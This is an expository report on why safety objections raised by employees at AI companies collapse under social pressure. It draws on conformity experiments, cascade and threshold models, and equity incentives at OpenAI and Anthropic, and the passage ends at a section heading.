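# Why safety objections inside AI companies collapse under social pressure, and what lets them last

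## What safety dissent is and how it can end

Safety dissent is an objection by someone inside an organization that a decision or practice is dangerous. At an artificial intelligence (AI) company, the objector may be a researcher who thinks a model needs more testing before release, an engineer who thinks the monitoring of AI agents is inadequate, or a board member who distrusts the chief executive's account of the risks. Some objections change the decision. In other cases, the objector withdraws the objection, goes quiet, resigns or loses their position.

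A common explanation for the failures is that objectors eventually give in to social pressure from colleagues, managers and investors who want them to stop. If that is right, it matters whether anonymity, a larger coalition or protected channels help. A coalition is the set of people who openly back the same objection. Protected channels are ways to raise concerns in which the law or company policy protects the user from retaliation, which is harm done to someone for raising a concern, from exclusion to dismissal. The claim that safety dissent usually collapses still needs testing, because it could be wrong about how often objections collapse or why.

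Safety dissent can take the form of voice or whistleblowing. Voice means raising a concern inside the organization with people who could act on it. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger, as an insider, to someone inside or outside the organization who could act on it. An engineer who reports a falsified test to the company's compliance office does both. An employee who complains to a friend on another team does neither, though the complaint may still be safety dissent.

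### Exit, voice and loyalty

The word "voice" in this sense comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, organization or state they depend on gets worse. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and added that using one does not rule out the other. For example, a researcher uses voice by arguing for a delay, exit by resigning when the company refuses, and voice again by explaining the resignation in public.

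According to *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* (Levine, 2013), loyalty causes people to choose voice over exit when both are open to them. Inside a company, loyalty can also discourage voice, since an employee who is loyal to colleagues may drop an argument that threatens their project.

Hirschman generally assumed that exit required no sacrifice unless loyalty made it painful, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. This fits a shopper who can buy another brand better than an employee, who loses a salary and often much more by leaving. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, a history of the idea, points out that Hirschman built his formal theory for consumers in product markets. An employee who finds that exit and voice both require too much sacrifice can also stay in the job and stop trying, which researchers call neglect. *All powerful voice* argues that studies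 of voice at work should routinely include exit, loyalty and neglect, because power underlies all of them.

When one person quits, it also affects those who stay. Hirschman (1994) described how voice suffers when an organization's most valuable members leave. If the employees who worry most about safety resign first, the next objector has fewer potential allies, and managers hear fewer objections even though the danger is the same.

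### Five endings

An objection, once someone has made it, can end in five ways:

- The company accepts it. Managers delay the release, add the test or drop the plan. Acceptance is often partial, as when an objector asks for three months and gets two weeks.
- It persists. The objector keeps making it, whether or not the company goes ahead.
- The objector retracts it. A retraction is a public withdrawal of an objection one has already made.
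- It lapses into silence. The objector stops raising it without ever taking it back.
- The objector leaves, or the company removes them. The objection then loses its advocate inside, although the former employee may go on making it from outside.

One objection can pass through several of these. It may persist for a year and then lapse, so any figure for how many objections last depends on how long the researcher tracks them. An objection can also last without succeeding, because a company can tolerate a permanent critic and change nothing.

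In this report, a safety objection collapses when the objector retracts it or lets it lapse even though nobody has answered it. An objector who learns that the danger was imaginary and says so is a different case, though the two can look the same to outsiders.

### Four readings of a retraction

An employee who objects to a release might sign a statement supporting it a week later for at least four reasons. The employee may have given in to pressure, agreeing in order to be accepted or to avoid punishment. Psychologists call this normative influence, and it leads to public compliance, in which a person goes along outwardly but still disagrees in private. Or the employee may have taken colleagues' views as evidence and been persuaded by them. This is informational influence, and it leads to private acceptance, a real change of mind. The employee may also have still believed the objection but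 decided that pressing it would do too much harm to themselves, the team or the company. Or the employee may have reexamined the objection and found that the case for it was weak.

Different evidence would support each reading.

| Reading | Private view afterward | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave way to pressure | Unchanged | Private messages from that week repeat the objection; threats, pleas or shunning came just before the retraction; the person objects again once among people who do not disapprove |
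| Persuaded by others | Changed | The person learned who disagreed and how strongly, but no new facts about the hazard; the new view holds after the person leaves the company |
| Judged the cost too high | Unchanged | Notes or conversations from the time weigh specific losses; the objection returns when those losses are no longer at stake |
| Found the case weak | Changed | The person can name the test result or argument that settled the matter; outsiders with no stake reach the same view from the same material |

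Social pressure and practical consequences are the hardest causes to separate, since a threat of dismissal is both. The distinction still matters in practice, because an anonymous channel should help someone who fears colleagues' disapproval but should do much less for someone who believes the objection will sink the company no matter who makes it. If the case for the objection was weak, retracting it is the right outcome, and a measure that kept it going would do harm.

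What people later say about why they backed down may be unreliable. They have a reason to say they were persuaded, because that sounds better than being afraid, while anyone who has since fallen out with the company has a reason to claim coercion. Documents from the time are better evidence, as are private or anonymous answers that researchers collect both before and after the pressure. More than one explanation may also be true, particularly when a group backs down. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023, when it agreed to take back the chief executive it had just dismissed.

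### What is particular to AI companies

Pay is the most obvious way in which the leading AI companies are unusual. They pay staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and partly in restricted stock units, which become shares after the employee has worked for a set period. This equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time, and an employee who leaves normally forfeits whatever has not vested.

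Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. Staff mostly wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees can turn shares into cash. OpenAI is still private and has delayed its expected initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The terms of a tender offer can make leaving more expensive. Fortune (2024) reported that when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock in December 2024, sellers needed stock units issued more than two years earlier and could each sell at most $10 million. If staff offered more stock than SoftBank wanted, current employees had priority over former ones. Someone who had resigned in protest a month earlier therefore risked being able to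 sell less than a current employee, even with fully vested shares.

Later sales were larger. Current and former staff sold roughly $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion more at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites a Bloomberg report. The valuation had risen by 70 percent in ten months. New shares dilute each holder's gain, but an employee who quit between the two sales and forfeited unvested stock still gave up a good part of that gain.

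Some AI companies are no longer private. SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counted about 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, based on the prospectus. At $83 each, they come to $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. The true value is lower because option holders must pay to turn their options into shares.

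Individual holdings also vary widely around the average. Prokerala's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) relayed estimates that 96 percent of staff hold more than $1 million, nearly 2,800 people more than $10 million and around 600 more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, gave a figure of at least 400 for the top group.

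Most of this wealth is not yet cash. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, as Fore reported, and may sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Once those limits lapse, the company will lose one source of leverage, its control over when holders of vested shares can sell. It will still have leverage through unvested stock. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its present staff have joined since. If their grants follow the four-year schedule common in the technology industry, much of their equity still depends on keeping the job.

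Equity does not necessarily silence people. Someone who has already sold $10 million of stock can live without a salary and may speak more freely than an ordinary employee with a mortgage. There are many such people. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion. The financial pressure on an objector depends on how much of their wealth speaking would put at risk, which may be little even when the total is enormous.

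Colleagues also have money at stake. A fall of one percent from the offering price would take about $2.3 billion off the Anthropic employee pool, or some $440,000 per employee on average. If staff expect a public objection to lower the price, they have their own reasons to want it withdrawn, even if no manager asks them to. Their motives are not always selfish. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity to charity, so an employee who plans to give most of the money away might drop an objection out of a sincere judgment that it would cost the recipients too much.

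When a company is raising money from outside investors, its managers may see an unwelcome safety warning as a threat to its finances as well as its schedule. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 14 percent, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI recently cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes.

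Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their senior staff tend to know one another, so a reputation as a troublemaker can spread among them. But these companies also compete hard for talent, and a sought-after researcher may have another offer within days. Leaving is probably easy for a few well-known scientists and hard for a junior member of a policy team.

Secrecy makes objections hard for outsiders to judge, since an objector who cannot show the evidence looks much like one who has none. Test results and training methods are confidential, and some employees have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticize the company.

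The harm that safety objectors fear often involves no broken law. An employee who discovers a forged inspection record can point to a broken rule, but one who thinks a company is releasing a model after too little testing may have only an estimate of what could go wrong. Colleagues can more easily dismiss an estimate as opinion, and the objector has more reason to doubt it. A year without an accident would not settle who was right, because the risk could have been serious even if nothing happened.

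### The selection problem

Objections that people quietly drop leave no public record, and those a company quietly accepts seldom leave one, since nobody resigns or calls a journalist. The cases that become known tend to involve senior people, open conflict or a departure, all of which are unusual.

An invented example shows how much this can mislead. Suppose employees raise 100 safety objections. The company accepts 50, 30 lapse, 5 persist, 5 are retracted and 10 end with the objector's departure. The public learns of 5 of the departures, 2 of the 10 objections that persisted or were retracted, 1 of the accepted objections and none of those that lapsed. Five of the eight publicly known cases therefore ended in departure. A reader of the news would conclude that most objectors lose or leave their jobs, although only one in ten did.

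If the company in the example instead accepted no objections and 80 lapsed, the public would know of seven cases instead of eight. A company that accepts half of all objections would look almost identical from outside to one that accepts none, so a collection of famous cases cannot establish how often safety dissent collapses. Case studies can still show how a particular objection ended, but an estimate of the rate has to include the people who kept quiet and the people who got their way. Experiments can do this because the researcher observes every participant, though the stakes are usually low. Surveys can reach employees who never went public, but they depend on memory and candor. A company's own records cover only the concerns that someone filed.

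## Theories of why objectors fall silent or give way

### Approval and evidence

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished normative influence, the pressure to please, from informational influence. They tested 101 students to see what weakens normative influence.

One experiment adapted a task by Solomon Asch, in which a student picks which of three lines matches a fourth after several people working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. Each student faced this situation 24 times. Students who sat with the others and answered aloud copied the wrong answer 7.1 times on average. Those who sat behind partitions and pressed a button copied it 5.9 times, only about a sixth less often. In Asch's own control group, people who judged alone averaged fewer than one error. Informational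 influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence of the correct one, may explain much of the remaining copying. But some students behind partitions did not realize that the others could not identify their answers, so complete anonymity would probably have helped more.

Writing the answer down first worked much better. Among students who answered face to face, the average fell to 2.5 when they first wrote each judgment on a sheet they signed and handed in. It fell to 1.7 when they first wrote it on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected. A company could copy this by having each reviewer write down a judgment before the meeting.

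Belonging to a team, by contrast, made students conform more. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the students behind partitions that they were competing as a team for theater tickets. These students copied an average of 12.5 wrong answers, more than twice as many as students behind partitions with no team. Every error counted against the team, so conforming hurt the teammates they felt obligated to. Staff at an AI company have much larger shared stakes than these students did.

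### Following those who went first

People who don't care about approval can still follow one another into a mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens in an informational cascade, where each person rationally copies those who went before and ignores their own information.

Suppose reviewers decide one after another whether to approve an AI model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has run a private test that is right 75 percent of the time. They see the earlier reviewers' decisions but not their test results.

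1. The first reviewer follows their own test.
2. The second works out the first reviewer's result from the decision. If the two results agree, the second makes the same decision. If they conflict, the evidence is even and the second tosses a coin.
3. If the first two have both approved, the third approves whatever their own test found, because two approvals outweigh one bad result.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third's approval and faces the same choice, as does everyone after.

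With 1,000 reviewers, the line decides correctly about 81 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one reviewer alone. A majority vote of all 1,000 tests would almost never be wrong, but most reviewers' decisions do not reveal their test results.

Publishing evidence helps here, but anonymity does not, because reviewers copy decisions regardless of who made them. If an average of one test result becomes public over the 1,000 decisions, the line is right 86 percent of the time, and with an average of ten it is right 98 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public result slightly weaker than one reviewer's private test can break a cascade, even after thousands of people have followed it.

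The order of speaking also matters. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows that person and ignores their own test results. It can therefore be better for junior staff to speak before senior staff, or for a company to hide early decisions until enough people have made theirs. The model fits a sign-off form better than a long technical argument, where colleagues can see each other's reasons and a run of contrary results can still change their minds.

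### Hiding an objection

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) studied people who, under social pressure, publicly state views they do not hold. He called this preference falsification. Unlike people in a cascade, they do not believe what their actions imply. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot.

In Kuran's model, people choose a public position by adding up its benefits to their reputation and their integrity. The reputational benefit grows with the number of others who back the same side, and people lose integrity when they misstate what they believe. Someone with strong private views will accept more disapproval before hiding them, but almost anyone may hide them if few enough others seem to support them.

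This can leave a group with two stable outcomes. In one of Kuran's examples, opposition to the government shrinks to nothing if people expect less than 20 percent of the group, weighted by influence, to join it, and grows until everyone has joined if they expect more. Nobody has to change their private view, only their estimate of other people's views. Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise even those who lead them. In September 1977 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fell. Kuran's *Now out of Never* argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled even themselves about the chance of an uprising.

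Employees who hear only support for a release may each conclude that they are the only doubter. An anonymous survey could correct this impression if the company published the totals, and adding random false "yes" answers, known as garbling, could protect respondents. But publishing the totals would not always lead many employees to object. In another of Kuran's examples, so few people privately want change that no shift in expectations would matter.

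### Thresholds and common knowledge

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Thresholds exist because acting gets safer as more people join. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, in which untenured teachers should have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

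Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign an objection, and each has a threshold, which is the number of signatures they need to see before adding their own. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 signs first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would sign, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two signatures. An outsider would conclude that the first company had a united workforce and the second had a lone crank, though their staffs are almost identical.

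If F(x) is the share of people with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when everyone whose threshold has been met has joined. The outcome depends heavily on chance. Granovetter calculated that when crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, either nobody or only one person acts in 51 percent of them. Friendships also affect who joins. If a friend's example counts double, a person with a threshold of 50 percent will join when only 48 percent have, provided that 15 of their 20 friends are among them.

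Real people do not follow exact thresholds, and this makes large groups less fragile than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25. Only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation when everyone followed their threshold exactly, but all of them did when people sometimes joined a little early or late. Groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as they were with exact thresholds, because they had fewer people who might fill a gap between thresholds by joining early. The outcome in a small safety team thus depends more on who happens to be in it than the outcome in a whole company does.

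People can also close a gap by talking. In the altered example, two employees have a threshold of 2. If they agree to sign together, each can count the other and the person who has already signed. That makes three signatures, so the person with threshold 3 signs, and then everyone else does.

Such an agreement works only if each party knows that the other knows about it. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) calls a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In its simplest example, an email lists its recipients, so each recipient can see who else received it. People who will act only if others do need that information, and they don't get it when the same message is sent by blind copy.

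An ordinary hotline hides reporters from one another, so fifty employees could report the same hazard and each think they were alone. A manager who moves a dispute from a company-wide discussion into separate private meetings has the same effect without forbidding anyone to speak. An information escrow, which holds reports unseen until a set number of them match, could let objectors learn about each other without exposing whoever reports first.

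Close-knit groups can produce common knowledge on their own, because a person's friends also know each other. In an earlier working paper, Chwe found that cliques create the common knowledge that collective action needs, and that bandwagon models such as Granovetter's make collective action look more fragile than it is.

### A decision rule

A simple rule connects these ideas to the choice an individual objector faces. Speak if

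*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*,

where *p* is the chance that speaking changes the decision, *V* is how much the employee values the change, *q* is the chance of punishment and *C* is its cost. Anonymity lowers *q*, but it may lower *p* as well, because managers cannot question an unknown objector or judge their expertise. A protected channel can lower *q*, or lower *C* by compensating people who suffer retaliation. It raises *p* only if it leads to someone with the power to change the decision.

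Each objector's risk can fall sharply as more people object. Suppose an employer will dismiss three objectors at random, and each objector has $2 million at stake. If only three people object, all three are dismissed and each loses $2 million. If 300 object, each has a 1 percent chance of dismissal and an expected loss of $20,000.

The rule also shows where a threshold might come from. Say an employee values stopping the release at $1 million and thinks signing would raise the chance of stopping it by five percentage points. Signing is then worth $50,000 to them, which exceeds the expected loss once more than 120 people object. An employee who values stopping the release at $10 million would need only 13 objectors, including themselves.

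However, each additional signature usually matters less as the list grows. If the 300th raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $1,000 to the first employee, much less than the $20,000 risk. That employee would do better to leave the signing to the other 299. Kuran avoided this problem by treating each person's influence as negligible from the start, so people in his model speak for the sake of reputation and integrity. This assumption fits a country better than a meeting of ten, where one objection may decide the outcome.

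The protection also depends on whether the employer dismisses a fixed number of objectors or a fixed share of them. If it dismisses a tenth of them instead of three, each objector's expected loss is $200,000 no matter how many people object.

The result fails most seriously when the employer can single out organizers. Suppose three of the 300 drafted the letter and the employer knows who they are. The average expected loss is still $20,000, but the three organizers face a loss of $2 million each and the other 297 face none. Nobody is then willing to draft the letter, even though 297 people would gladly sign it.

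An employer can break up a large coalition by threatening a few of its members. Suppose it announces that it will dismiss the three most senior signers of a letter, and that anyone can withdraw safely before then. The three most senior withdraw, which puts the next three in danger, and they withdraw too. If everyone would rather retract than lose $2 million, all the signers eventually withdraw, although the employer never intended to dismiss more than three people. Concealing who wrote the letter would not prevent this, because the employer would still know the signers' seniority.

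Sharing the financial loss could protect objectors whom the employer singles out for dismissal. If all 300 pledged $20,000 to a common fund, the resulting $6 million could fully repay any three people who lost $2 million each. Each member would then lose $20,000 whoever was dismissed, the same as the expected loss if the employer chose three people at random. The pledges would have to be binding, and money would not replace a lost career or a visa.

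### Objecting out of loyalty

In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, Packer (2008) proposed that belonging to a group can be a reason to object as well as a reason to keep quiet. His normative conflict model separates dissent, in which people challenge a group's norms to change them, from disengagement, in which they distance themselves from the group. Strongly committed members usually conform, but they are likely to challenge a norm that clashes with another standard they care about, especially if they think the norm harms the group.

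*Loyal rebels?* (2017) applied the model to employees. The model holds that people who identify strongly with their organization conform when they see little wrong with how it works, and dissent when they see a large gap between its practices and a better standard. An engineer who is proud of the company may therefore fight a decision to skip a test because an accident would ruin the company, while a colleague who cares less about it may look for another job.

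Committed members can still be torn between keeping the group stable now and improving it in the long run, according to *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions*. In two experiments, they were more willing to dissent than weakly committed members when the researchers put participants in a frame of mind that favors long-term goals. A release deadline probably makes people favor short-term goals instead.

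The same loyalty can end an objection if colleagues persuade the objector that pressing it will harm the company more than the hazard will. Evidence about how serious the hazard is might counter that argument.

How a group treats dissenters depends partly on its norms. *The Impact of Individualist and Collectivist Group Norms* found in an experiment with 113 participants that when a group's norms favored collectivism, people rated members who agreed with the group above those who dissented. Among strongly committed members, this preference weakened when the norms favored individualism. A second experiment with 87 participants had the same result. A company might therefore reduce the social penalty for objecting by treating disagreement as part of the job.

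### Where the theories disagree

The theories imply different things about the three remedies.

| Theory | Anonymity | Protected channel | Larger coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative influence | Helps | Helps little if colleagues find out and disapprove | Helps, because disapproval is no longer unanimous |
| Informational cascade | No direct effect | Helps if it makes new evidence public | Helps only if members judged independently |
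| Preference falsification | Helps most if the totals become public | Helps little while reports stay secret | Helps greatly past a tipping point |
| Thresholds and common knowledge | Can hurt by hiding how many object | Helps if it tells objectors about each other | Can be decisive, but one gap may stop it |
| Decision rule | Lowers risk, perhaps influence too | Lowers risk; influence depends on who receives the report | Spreads risk unless the employer picks its targets |
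| Normative conflict | Matters less to loyal objectors | Helps if it leads to someone who can fix the problem | Less necessary for loyal objectors |

The theories disagree most sharply about whether commitment to a group makes people conform or object. Deutsch and Gerard found that putting students who were strangers into a team more than doubled their conformity, even though conforming hurt the team. Packer's normative conflict model predicts that committed members who see such harm will resist. The finding and the model are compatible if the students felt little attachment to a team that existed for one session, or did not think their errors would harm it. But if long-serving employees who believe a release will damage the company still object less than their detached colleagues, the model is wrong about them.

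The theories also differ on whether a large majority is hard to move. If fear of punishment holds it together, each new member makes it stronger. If it is a cascade, later members don't strengthen it, and one good public test may reverse it. A majority sustained by preference falsification can also collapse suddenly, but this happens when people learn what their colleagues think, even without new evidence about the hazard. To find out which kind of majority it has, a company could show the test results to one group of teams and the results of an anonymous poll of employees to another, then count how many people in each group change their public position.

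## Conformity experiments on majorities and allies

### Asch's line experiments

In the 1950s, Asch ran experiments to test whether people would publicly deny what they could plainly see when everyone around them did. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the largest of these experiments, with 123 male students at three colleges. Each student sat in a classroom with about seven others, who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, and the real participant spoke second to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, all the others gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line at least three quarters of an inch too long or too short. They did not argue with the participant or act surprised by his answers.

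A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their judgments without knowing anyone else's, made errors less than 1 percent of the time. The students who faced the majority made errors 36.8 percent of the time. Asch (1951), *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments*, reported an error rate of 32 percent in an earlier, smaller experiment.

Some people resisted far more reliably than others. Of the 123 students, 29 never yielded, while 35 yielded on at least eight of the 12 trials, including six who yielded every time. If each student had had the average 36.8 percent chance of yielding on each trial, fewer than one in 200 would have held out to the end, but almost one in four did.

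Students also differed in their reasons for yielding or holding out, according to interviews reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Some who held out said they had come to think the majority was right but felt obliged to report what they saw. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they must be wrong, while others went along despite suspecting that the rest were following the first speaker like sheep. The same public answer could therefore come from private acceptance or mere compliance. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is another reason to distrust people's later accounts of why they dropped an objection.

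When Asch tripled the number of trials with a wrong majority to 36 for another 19 students, the error rate was 37.6 percent, almost the same as before. No student who held out for the first eight of these trials gave way later. Asch suspected that people stuck to their first course because they felt committed to it. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, likewise says that people are more likely to conform when they haven't already committed to a different opinion. An employee who objects at the first meeting may therefore find it easier to object at the fifth than one who has kept quiet through four. But Asch's students faced the same mild pressure throughout a single session, while a company can increase the pressure from week to week.

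### How large a majority has to be

Asch also varied the number of people who gave the wrong answer, from one to 15. A single opponent had little effect, but three had almost as much effect as any larger group.

The table compares his results with two later theories. The psychologist Bibb Latané's social impact theory holds that influence grows with the number of people exerting it, but that each additional person adds less than the one before. Its formula is I = s × N^t, where I is the influence, N is the number of people, s is a constant and t is less than one. Brian Mullen's theory holds that people pay more attention to themselves, and conform more, as the majority makes up a larger share of the group. When one person faces a majority of N, that share is N/(N + 1). In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) chose constants that make the theories give similar predictions for a majority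 of three: 20 × N^0.46 percent for Latané's and 44 × N/(N + 1) percent for Mullen's.

| Opponents | Errors observed | Latané's prediction | Mullen's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 28% | 29% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 35.1% | 38% | 35% |
| 9 | 35.1% | 55% | 40% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 70% | 41% |

With these constants, both theories greatly overstate the effect of a single opponent, and Latané's also overstates the effect of a large majority. Other experiments have produced different curves. In one that Bond reviewed, 154 students judged lines and answered privately, and conformity rose steadily as the majority grew from two to seven. Bond doubted any single formula could fit all the evidence. In his analysis of 125 experiments, the effect of majority size depended on whether people answered publicly or privately and whether they met the majority face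 to face.

Asch's result suggests that an objector in a company can face nearly as much pressure in a meeting of four people as in a meeting of 16. When three colleagues in a small review oppose the objector, it would help little to know that the rest of the company has not taken sides, unless one of those uncommitted people is also in the room.

### One ally

An ally made much more difference than the size of the majority. Asch reported that when one other person in the room always gave the correct answer, participants made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. They felt warmly toward this partner and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had stayed independent.

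The partner might have helped because he was right or just because he disagreed with the others. To find out, Asch had one actor give a different wrong answer from the majority's. In some groups, the majority chose the worst line and this dissenter chose one closer to the truth. The majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. In other groups, the majority chose the moderately wrong line and the dissenter chose the worst one, and participants made errors only 9 percent of the time.

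In 1971, the psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine tested the effect of an ally who answered visual questions correctly but wore very thick glasses and appeared to have poor eyesight. He still reduced conformity, though less than an ally with normal sight did. A colleague from another department who lacks the expertise to judge a hazard might therefore still help a safety researcher to keep objecting, though another safety researcher would probably help more.

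Asch's participants disagreed with their equals, whereas an employee often has to refuse a superior. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are closer to that situation. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants did not know were fake. In the standard version, 26 of 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a variation that Milgram published in 1965, each participant worked alongside two actors posing as participants. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only four of 40 participants then went on to 450 volts.

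The actors offered moral support, and they also showed that a person could defy the experimenter without being punished. In a company that dismisses the first two people who refuse, a third employee would learn that refusing is punished. Milgram's result is good evidence that visible refusals can spread when they go unpunished, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they are punished.

### When the ally defects or leaves

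Asch then had the ally join the majority halfway through the experiment. For the first six trials, the ally answered correctly, and 18 of 27 participants made no errors. After the ally switched, errors rose abruptly, and participants yielded about as often as people who had never had an ally. Resisting together did not make them more independent afterward, although Asch had expected it to.

Asch suspected that participants were reacting to the partner's desertion as well as to being alone, so he repeated the experiment with a partner who left the room after six trials. The participant had been told beforehand that the partner had an appointment with the dean, so that his leaving would not seem suspicious. Errors rose after he left, but less than when the partner joined the majority.

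The extra member of the majority is unlikely to explain the difference, because majorities of four to 15 had much the same effect. An ally who defects, unlike one who leaves, gives the participant a reason to doubt their own eyes, since someone who had seen the correct answer now appears to see something else, and also shows that even a friend may disapprove of the participant's position. The experiment cannot show which effect matters more. Its evidence is fairly thin, because Asch tested few people and published the comparison as a graph without a statistical test.

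Still, this is the closest laboratory parallel to a colleague's retraction, such as when an OpenAI board member called in November 2023 for the return of the chief executive he had voted to dismiss. It suggests that a retraction harms the remaining objectors more than silence or a resignation does. Someone who can no longer bear the pressure might do less damage by going quiet than by signing a statement for the other side. This also gives a company that wants to end an objection a reason to ask for that signature. However, a resignation in protest differs from leaving for an appointment with the dean, because it could encourage those who stay by showing how seriously the objector took the danger, or frighten them by showing what objectors stand to lose.

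In another version, the whole group began by giving correct answers, then its members gradually switched to the wrong answer until the participant was alone on the sixth trial. Participants almost always stayed independent while at least one other person agreed with them, but conformity rose sharply once they were alone. If coalitions behave in the same way, an objection may survive the loss of most of its supporters and then fail when only one is left. Granovetter's threshold model instead predicts that each departure can trigger another by taking the group below someone else's threshold. Asch's students had no punishment to fear, and the threshold model may fit better when people do, because the protection of a large group then matters.

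### Private answers and later checks

Fourteen students in another of Asch's experiments heard the majority speak but wrote down their own answers. Their error rate was 12.5 percent, about a third of the usual rate. On the trials where the majority chose the worst line, none of them copied it. In all ten of their errors on those trials, they compromised by choosing the line between the majority's answer and the correct one.

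This effect is much larger than the one Deutsch and Gerard found when they put students behind partitions, which reduced copying by only a sixth. The two experiments differed in several ways, and 14 people are too few for a precise estimate. The written answers also weren't fully private, since according to Asch, all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's.

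Asch also told 11 students that he would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show them which of their answers had been right. Their error rate was 36.7 percent, practically the same as without the warning. He reasoned that knowing about a future check does not remove a person's doubts about which answer is correct. Employees who give way on a safety question often know that events may later prove them wrong, but in Asch's experiment, at least, that kind of knowledge did not help people resist.

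### Replications, money and opinions

Many researchers have repeated the line experiment. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual. Around 1980, a British team found little conformity among students and called Asch's result a "child of its time," but other British studies from the same period did find conformity. A Canadian study in 1990 found none. Some of the variation is probably chance, because the margin of error on one of Asch's estimates was about ten percentage points in either direction.

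Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cited an average error rate of 25 percent across 44 close replications and ran a new one with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant sat with five actors, who gave wrong answers on six of ten trials. Participants who received only a flat fee of 20 Swiss francs made errors 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who received an additional franc for each correct answer. The additional payment reduced conformity by about a quarter, although a franc is a small sum.

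Earlier experiments with cash rewards had mixed results. In a 1996 study that Franzen and Mader describe, Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, while two actors gave wrong answers. A $20 prize for the most accurate participants cut conformity by about half when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who are strongly motivated to be right may rely on others only when they can't see the answer themselves. Judging whether an AI model is safe enough to release is much more like the hard task.

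The Swiss experiment paid people for being correct. In a company where staff own a lot of stock, an employee may earn more by agreeing with colleagues than by being right. Paying people to agree should increase conformity, so the Swiss result doesn't show that high stakes protect dissent.

After the line-judging task, Franzen and Mader asked the same people five yes-or-no questions about politics. The actors in each group all gave the same answer to a question, which was yes in some groups and no in others. When the actors said trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants agreed, compared with 29 percent when the actors said they should not. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. The questions were moderate, and participants may have given them little thought. The experiment also recorded only what people said aloud, so some may have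 changed their minds while others may just have avoided an awkward disagreement.

### How a minority can move a majority

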